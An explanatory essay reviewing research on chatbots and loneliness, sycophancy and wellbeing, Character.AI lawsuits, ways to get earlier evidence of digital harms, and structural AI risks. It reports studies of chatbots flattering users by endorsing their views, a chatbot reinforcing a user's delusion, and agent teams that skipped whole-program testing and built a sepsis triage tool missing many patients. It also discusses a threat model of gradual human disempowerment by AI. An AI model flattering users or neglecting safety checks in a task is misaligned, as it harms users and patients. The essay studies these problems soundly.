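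After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people who used either voice version ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. No coefficient for these comparisons exceeded 0.04, which is tiny whether it represents points on the four-point loneliness scale or standard deviations. People who used the expressive voice also ended up less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed.

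Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can therefore show how kinds of chatbot differ, but not whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how friendly a chatbot should be. They altered an AI model's internal calculations to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

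At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points. The warmer versions also improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who used them still felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

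By the end of the month, warm and cold versions had much the same effect on a combined score of loneliness and social connection. The warmer versions did better by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. This estimate is much more precise than the Replika result and makes a large difference unlikely, at least within a month. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06. A second study of 1,506 people who used the chatbot only once allows some comparison with light use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

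*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) examined how sycophancy affects people's relationships. Its longest trial had 1,364 American participants. Those assigned to a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. One version endorsed their views, another stayed neutral and a third challenged them.

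People who had used the agreeable version were 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who had used the neutral one, though they did not spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem less satisfying by comparison.

This was a secondary result. Of the trial's four main outcomes, only people's preference for advice from AI over advice from humans changed significantly. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, 500 participants tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the agreeable one.

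### Momentary relief and lasting change

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the trials compared different things:

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Main social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | A companion chatbot with none | Less lonely just after chatting |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Replika with word games | No overall difference in loneliness |
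| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Versions of ChatGPT | Very small differences in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm chatbots with cold ones | No clear difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | An agreeable chatbot with a neutral one | Less satisfaction with other people |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI with one day | Less lonely without AI |

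A chatbot can relieve a person's loneliness every evening while making them lonelier over time. Suppose each chat lowers a man's loneliness by 5 points on a 100-point scale for an hour, but he chats instead of phoning friends, so his usual level of loneliness rises by one point a week. After six weeks, he is lonelier just after a chat than he was before he first tried one. Yet a researcher who compared his loneliness just before and just after each chat would find that every chat helped.

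No trial has shown that this happens. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness did not increase from day to day, but a week may be too short for friendships to suffer. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to measure people's loneliness over months, at times when they hadn't just used a chatbot.

The type of product also matters. A lonely person who opens a companion app wants company and may get some relief. Someone who asks ChatGPT to correct a spreadsheet gets little relief to make up for the conversation they didn't have with a colleague. The two kinds of trial also involve different people. Most of Fang's participants had never used a companion chatbot, whereas everyone in Zhao's trial was an established user whose habits AI could already have changed.

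People can use a chatbot for support without becoming lonelier. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an app designed to improve well-being became slightly less lonely relative to a comparison group, by 0.03 standard deviations, and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging. These benefits are too small for a student to notice.

### People who already use AI for company

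Researchers can assign people a chatbot for a month, but they can't easily create the attachment that people form over a year. To study that, they need people who chose to use one. There are many such people. A third of Kirk's British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites a study in which 63% of teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

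*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. Many critics expect this harm. However, nearly two thirds of the participants had dropped out by the second survey, and the study's statistical correction for this works only if its assumptions about the missing people are right. The link might also have another cause, such as a marriage breaking down between the surveys, which could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for comfort.

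In Fang's trial, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after allowing for their starting scores. The researchers randomly assigned which version people used, but not how long they used it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the 1998 HomeNet results.

In their 2026 *Psychological Science* paper, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn addressed the relationship in both directions. Zhao and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that observational research can't separate the effects of AI from earlier differences in people's social lives.

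### The Character.AI lawsuits

The most serious allegations against chatbots concern individuals. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes an intense relationship he had with chatbots on Character.AI before his death. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, and other families later brought similar cases.

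In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could justify a claim, so the ruling was not evidence that the chatbots had caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided what had caused the deaths.

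If such a case reached trial, the evidence could be better than in the inquest into Molly Russell's death. A record of a chatbot conversation contains what the child wrote as well as read, with timestamps. It might show whether suicidal thoughts appeared before or after the child began using the service, and whether the chatbot encouraged them or suggested getting help. Company documents might show that staff knew of a danger and had a cheap way to reduce it. But even a complete record can't show what the child would have done without the chatbot.

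Lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is, and neither can trials of ordinary size. If none of 2,000 participants suffers a severe harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,000, which would be 150,000 people among 100 million users. Researchers also monitor participants for their safety, and a month may be too short for the worst cases to develop. So the reassuring averages in these trials don't rule out grave harm to a small minority.

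Collections of cases can at least show how severe harm develops. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes research based partly on chat logs that people submitted to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, began collecting evidence after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and started cutting off relatives. One of the papers compares the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going. Such research is useful for designing safeguards, but people who came to no harm from a long, strange conversation have little reason to submit it.

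### What psychologists said they did not know

In October 2026 the AI Psychological Research Coalition, a new group of academics and campaigners, held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reports that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. Participants agreed on seven areas that urgently needed research, which SmarterArticles lists:

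- mental illness, including crises and deaths;
- thinking and learning;
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships;
- emotion regulation and identity;
- overreliance and dependency;
- how people judge information;
- the development of children and adolescents.

These headings cover a large part of psychology, so the list reflects how little is known more than it provides a research plan. It includes areas where harm might occur, but not how it might occur. Loneliness caused by practical use would belong under social functioning, but that heading wouldn't have led anyone to think of the phone call about the chicken.

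Some speakers were more certain. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and partner in the event, declared a "public health emergency" and said that "not even the companies building it understand the psychological damage" their products can cause. If so, nobody can be sure how large the damage is. The trials so far have found only small average effects, which do not amount to an emergency, though rare severe harms might.

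The lack of evidence about children is particularly serious. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped organize the conference, surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils. More than half used chatbots, and in a typical classroom two to four children said they would rather interact with AI than with another child their age. Yet the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues recruited adults, and the average age in Fang's was about 40. Adults formed most of their friendships before chatbots existed, so a month of chatting may affect them much less than it would affect a 12-year-old who is still learning to make friends.

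Experts in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* point out that most research on AI treatments has examined short-term relief in mild to moderate cases. Long-term effects, especially on severely ill people, are largely unknown.

### The internet at the same stage

ChatGPT is four years old. When the web had been popular for about that long, the best-known evidence on loneliness was the 1998 HomeNet paper, which had 169 participants and no control group. The four largest chatbot trials have together randomized about 5,000 people. Researchers also now know to ask about displacement and to pay a comparison group, partly because of HomeNet's problems.

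The evidence about AI is worse in one respect, because none of these trials asked people to use or give up AI for longer than four weeks. The HomeNet team followed families long enough to see early harms appear and mostly fade. A four-week trial in 1995 could have missed both the harms and the later improvement.

The technology is changing at least as quickly. Ibrahim's team ran its experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Kirk's team used a model much smaller than the leading ones. Neither team tested an assistant that remembers years of a person's life and can do a day's work alone. People could take many more of their small requests to such an assistant instead of to one another.

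The harms found in HomeNet may have faded because the participants' friends came online. Harms from AI assistants may not fade in the same way, because a chatbot does not put its users in touch with their friends, even if those friends also use it. As more people get their answers from AI, fewer will ask each other, so even people who never use a chatbot may hear from others less often.

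## Anticipating harms from more advanced AI

When Zhao and colleagues published their trial of giving up AI assistants, many people had already built habits around using them. Several researchers who have studied social media expect evidence about AI to keep arriving late unless scientists and governments change how they work.

### Getting evidence sooner

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) argues that digital technology is developing faster than scientists can assess it. Orben is one of the sceptics in the dispute over teenagers and social media. The University of Cambridge's account of the paper describes a "failing cycle" in which companies spend too little on safety research, leaving the work to academics who lack money and data. Good evidence about causes then comes late, so governments find it harder to regulate, and companies that expect no regulation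 have even less reason to pay for research.

To see how their proposals would work, imagine a homework chatbot with two million teenage users. It remembers past conversations and will chat about anything once the homework is done.

Orben and Matias suggest a public registry of harms, like those for car crashes or polluted rivers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how such a registry might work. Staff would log early reports of serious incidents without confirming them, then move each suspected harm up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Scientists could use the registry to decide what to study, and companies could start work on safer designs before anyone had proved the danger.

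The registry would attract many false alarms. If the chatbot had two million teenage users, and 5% of teenagers became depressed each year whatever software they used, 100,000 of its users would become depressed. If one in a hundred of their families blamed the chatbot, the registry would receive 1,000 reports about a harmless product. A comparison with a similar chatbot would be more informative. If both had two million users but one drew five times as many reports, the difference would deserve a study, unless a television programme had just criticized that chatbot and could have prompted the reports. A registry would also miss harms that families don't notice, such as a boy no longer ringing a classmate for help with homework.

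Researchers usually try to prove a harm before they test remedies, but Orben and Matias would do both at once. A company could switch off its chatbot's memory for a random half of users while researchers were still investigating whether the feature harmed anyone. If pupils without the feature saw more of their friends than pupils who had it, the trial would have tested a remedy and identified part of a cause. Orben is helping to run a similar trial on social media. *In search of causality* (net.wars, 2026) reports that in January 2026, during a parliamentary debate about children's social media use, she and Dan Lewer, a researcher in Bradford, announced a six-week trial of limiting teenagers' use. The drawback of this approach is that researchers will sometimes test remedies for harms that don't exist, and some pupils may lose a feature that was helping them.

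Orben and Matias also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies. Panels of experts, or of the people affected, would set the standard, and would lower it further if a company obstructed research. A lower standard catches more real harms but also raises more false alarms. Suppose researchers suspect AI products of 100 different harms, of which ten are real:

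| | Strict standard | Lower standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a real harm | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of a false alarm about an imaginary harm | 5% | 20% |
| Average number of real harms caught, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Average number of false alarms, out of 90 | 4.5 | 18 |

The lower standard catches three more real harms and raises 13.5 more false alarms. It is worth adopting if missing a real harm is more than 4.5 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. That is probably true if the response is a trial or a reminder to take a break, but it may well be false if the response is to shut down a service that helps weaker pupils pass their exams.

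Some people want to act on weak evidence in addition to running tests. Mock (2025) argues in *How to Legislate in a Half-Known World* that lawmakers should act on a rational review of the available evidence without waiting for definitive proof. The technology researcher Ravi Iyer, quoted in Computer Weekly, proposes presuming that social media is unsafe for children and making companies prove otherwise.

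If the same rule applied to the homework chatbot, its maker could run a large trial. With about 5,000 pupils in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of ruling out an average harm of 0.05 standard deviations if the chatbot were harmless. A company with two million users could easily recruit that many pupils. But the trial could not rule out severe harm to one pupil in 100,000, or harm that takes five years to appear, so the law would have to specify how much proof was enough.

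### What earlier panics can teach

In 1941 Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared many of them to alcoholics. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) recounts her study along with eighteenth-century fears of "reading mania" and later fears about television.

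Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology has become popular and the public starts worrying about that instead.

Public alarm about a new technology is weak evidence of harm, since so many new media have caused alarm. But this history doesn't show how many of the earlier fears were wrong, so we can't use it to conclude that fears about AI will also turn out to be false alarms, or to estimate a false-alarm rate for the table above. Parents could stop worrying about radio once their children preferred television, whether or not anyone had shown that radio was harmless. Lists of panics also tend to leave out warnings that proved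 correct, such as those about cigarettes, because people don't remember them as panics.

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, try to keep AI researchers from starting from scratch again. They sort the faults of social media research into five groups:

- questions that treat one technology as the sole cause of a change in mental health;
- poor measures, above all people's own estimates of their screen time;
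- samples that leave out poorer countries and minority groups;
- designs and analyses that cannot show cause;
- policies that go further than the evidence.

A study of the homework chatbot could avoid most of these problems. It could test whether giving 13-year-olds full answers rather than hints makes them less likely to ask a classmate for help, instead of testing whether AI harms pupils in general. If pupils donated their chat records, researchers could separate requests for answers from requests for comfort. The study could also include schools with very few teachers, where the chatbot may not replace anyone.

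Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to begin with interviews and observation and run large experiments later, but Orben and Matias want to abandon that kind of sequence because it takes too long. The better choice depends on how the evidence will be used. For example, switching off a chatbot's memory for some users takes few resources and is easy to undo, so there is little reason to delay a trial.

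The case for waiting for evidence is stronger for laws and guidelines. The American Academy of Pediatrics once advised no more than two hours of screens a day for children over two, but dropped that limit in 2016 after a review found too little evidence for it. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested that the law had no effect.

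### Watching how companies make money

Another approach is to look at companies' incentives, which outsiders can often identify before anyone can measure a product's effects. For example, in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders blamed the harms of social media on five features that they also saw in AI: advertising, surveillance, the rapid spread of content, the difficulty of leaving a service, and monopoly.

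Schneier and Sanders expected AI companies to come under pressure to put advertisements in conversations. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) reports that OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users. That forecast was about business, but Schneier and Sanders worried most that people would be unable to tell a paid recommendation from an honest answer. Researchers still need to measure how often that happens.

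Incentives can also explain harms that look like technical faults. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. An outsider who knew about these pressures would have had good reason to check the braking system.

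However, the size of an effect is hard to predict from incentives. Advertising has paid for newspapers, television and social media, which affected people's lives in very different ways. In the early 1990s Kapor and Dyson described how companies might profit from holding people's attention, but neither foresaw how phones would affect teenagers' sleep. Some harms can also occur without a bad incentive. For example, people might phone their mothers less because a chatbot answers their cooking questions, even if a charity runs the chatbot.

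Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, wants outsiders to check what companies do. Social media companies once voluntarily gave researchers access to data but later withdrew much of that access. In 2023, for example, Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Belli notes that the main AI safety laws in the European Union and California still rely mostly on companies' own assessments. He prefers the European approach to food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples.

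Auditors could pose as pupils using the homework chatbot and count how often it recommended a sponsor's product or kept a conversation going past midnight. They could repeat the test on every new version. But test accounts can't show whether children lose friends through using the chatbot, so auditors would also need real users' records, which only the users and the company can see. Those records contain children's secrets, so the law would have to protect the children's privacy from auditors as well.

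Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, thinks rules should address a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. In *History’s message about regulating AI*, published by Brookings, he recalls an Ohio school board that condemned the steam railway as "a device of Satan". Governments did better, he argues, when they regulated railway prices and workers' safety and left the tracks and switches alone. But in 1893, more than sixty years after the first American railways opened, Congress did regulate the equipment. It required automatic couplers and better brakes because so many railway workers were dying or losing limbs.

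Wheeler's approach works well for harms with an obvious cause, such as a hand crushed between two railway cars. A rule against hidden advertising to children would also fit this approach, since it could apply to any chatbot. The approach works less well for loneliness, because researchers were still arguing about the internet's effect on it decades later. In the meantime, watching incentives would help a regulator decide where to look, but it would not justify assuming that the harm exists.

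### How quickly AI changes society

Regulating proven effects also requires enough time to prove them. Wheeler points out that the spindle, a symbol of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. By contrast, Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which four in five British teenagers were already using generative AI. Matias says that technology products now change daily or weekly, so research can be out of date before it is finished.

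Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who doubted the warnings about election deepfakes, think society has more time than this suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A hospital can buy a new model in a day, but it may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They recommend spreading the technology's benefits while making society more resilient, so that people can cope with unforeseen harms.

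AI has not so far caused a large rise in unemployment, which fits this view. But teenagers can start confiding in chatbots without any institution's approval, so effects on private life could come much sooner than effects on hospitals or factories. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws about harms from current AI, such as deepfakes.

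### When agents act for people

A social media feed selects posts, but a person decides how to respond to them. AI agents can carry out tasks themselves, such as writing software or booking appointments. They increasingly work in teams or interact with other people's agents, so testing one agent alone may not show how several behave together.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did the work. In other runs a manager divided it among eight programmers, all using the same AI model. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals were incompatible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients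 would cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching cases. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent, or about 16 more missed cases out of 28. With two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less.

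The ranking changed on another task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted how its teams of agents would behave by testing one agent, or even a team on one task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on patient data, so they noticed fewer failures. When they did notice one, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

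This was a mediation analysis, with the same weakness as the one in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. The remedies provide better evidence because the researchers imposed them. Making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, and having the manager write down the safety requirements, brought teams close to the single agent's results on most models. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. All the models came from Anthropic, so the results may differ for others.

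*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. In one of its four settings, agents acting for different researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

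In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request. The request almost always went to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents met the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the rule.

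The right remedy varied between settings, and when people send agents into a shared system, there may be nobody who can impose one. The comparison also favours the single agent because it saw everyone's requests, which rival companies would probably not allow.

Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. People who received the warning tended to take the emptier road.

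This is a self-defeating prediction of the kind Merton described. Testing a single agent would have revealed nothing wrong, because it is sensible to avoid a road that others are about to fill. The harm appeared only because so many agents reasoned the same way. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road, so the severity depends on the model.

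### Harms at the end of long causal chains

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that discussions of AI risk focus too much on misuse and accidents, which are often only the last step in a causal chain. They add a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation in a way that pushes even careful people towards harmful choices.

A technology can do great harm while working exactly as intended, as railways may have done by helping to cause the First World War. European armies planned to move by train on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. A country that feared attack therefore had little time to wait, and its defensive steps could look like preparation for an invasion. Historians still dispute how much this contributed to the war.

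AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country that can hide its missile submarines can wait during a crisis, because it could still retaliate after an attack. If its rival used AI to track those submarines, the country might fear losing them and escalate first, even if neither side used AI in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. With so many uncertain steps, events are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but governments could also intervene at several points. For instance, they could monitor whether submarines are becoming easier to find, and negotiate before a crisis begins.

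Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition will push companies to replace their staff, and those that refuse will lose business. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits will depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Companies that gain from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and culture, making the change harder to stop.

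The milder outcome is that people live comfortably but have little say in how society works. In the worst case, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) simplifies the process to a flowchart in which capable AI causes job losses, which leave people unable to meet basic needs. The flowchart is easier to check but omits obvious ways to prevent that outcome, such as welfare payments or public ownership of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that welfare would make people even more dependent on the government.

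Kulveit and colleagues' claim about taxes is one of the weaker steps in their argument. They compare future governments with states that live on natural resources and respond less to their citizens. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one while earning vast sums from it, so strong institutions may protect people even when a government needs their taxes less. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, police and soldiers, and nobody knows whether such institutions would last if AI did those jobs too.

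In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance that could slow it, such as protests, strikes and new political movements. He thinks people may react so strongly to the expectation of advanced AI that their reaction disrupts society before the technology does. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect economic pressure to overcome much of the opposition.

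The history of social media partly supports both views. Parents, legislators and juries did resist, as Jedlička would expect. But they took well over a decade, and most Australian teenagers still used the banned platforms months after the law took effect.

Delay matters more for gradual disempowerment than for social media, which parliaments can still regulate after twenty years of argument. Gradual disempowerment may remove people's ability to reverse it; for example, workers can't threaten to strike once nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track early signs, including AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI. Labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. A steep fall would support the first part of their argument, that AI could replace human labour, but would not show that governments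 had stopped listening to voters.

### Preparing for causal chains that nobody has listed

Researchers can look for these early signs because Kulveit and colleagues described the steps that would lead to the harm. To catch a harm whose causes are unknown, researchers would have to monitor outcomes without knowing what might change them. They could regularly measure how much people sleep, how much time they spend with friends, how well they do on exams without AI help, and how often they ask one another for advice.

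Testing 100 outcomes that AI did not affect would produce about five false alarms at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers could repeat the tests elsewhere and pursue only the changes that appeared twice, which would leave an average of 0.25 false alarms. But if each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real harm, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

Monitoring also can't establish that AI caused a change without a comparison. Facebook opened to colleges in stages because its servers could not handle them all at once, and an AI company could deliberately stage a release to create a comparison group. For example, 100 schools chosen at random from 200 might get the homework chatbot a year before the others. If friendships weakened in the first group, the comparison could reveal it even if nobody had predicted how the chatbot would have that effect. It would also include pupils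 who never used the chatbot. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, but without a comparison group it could look only for signs of misuse.

The waiting schools would have to go without similar products, or the comparison would fail as it did in the HomeNet experiment. A regulator might therefore have to delay several companies' products at once. Pupils in the waiting schools would lose a year of any benefits, and the comparison would still not detect a harm that took five years to develop.

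This is a reason to keep the decision reversible, as Collingridge advised. A school could sign short contracts and keep enough teachers who can run a lesson without the chatbot. A law could let pupils take their records to another service, which would address Schneier and Sanders's worry about products that are hard to leave. These precautions cost money every year, and a school that never has a problem may see them as waste.

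Competition makes reversibility harder to maintain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected America to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. Countries may need to agree on limits, as they did in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But scientists had already worked out how those chemicals destroyed ozone, and it would be much harder to negotiate over a harm that nobody can describe.

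Philosophers call a more general version of this problem cluelessness. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Hitler. He argued that if people can't foresee most of what follows from their actions, consequences can't be their main guide to what is right.

In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished cases where ignorance of an action's effects is fairly harmless from cases where it is not. Helping someone across a road may change who meets whom, and so which children are born, but it seems reasonable to ignore these changes because there is no reason to expect them to be bad rather than good. In what Greaves called complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a chatbot may leave people more time for their friends while giving them fewer reasons to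 call, and nobody can assume that these effects cancel out.

Being unable to predict a product's effects is a poor reason to treat it as safe just because nobody has identified a harm, or as dangerous just because someone might. A staged, reversible release at least lets people learn something about the effects before they commit to the product. But waiting also has consequences that nobody can foresee. If delaying a medical AI by a year leads to a thousand deaths, it also prevents whatever those people and their future descendants would have done.
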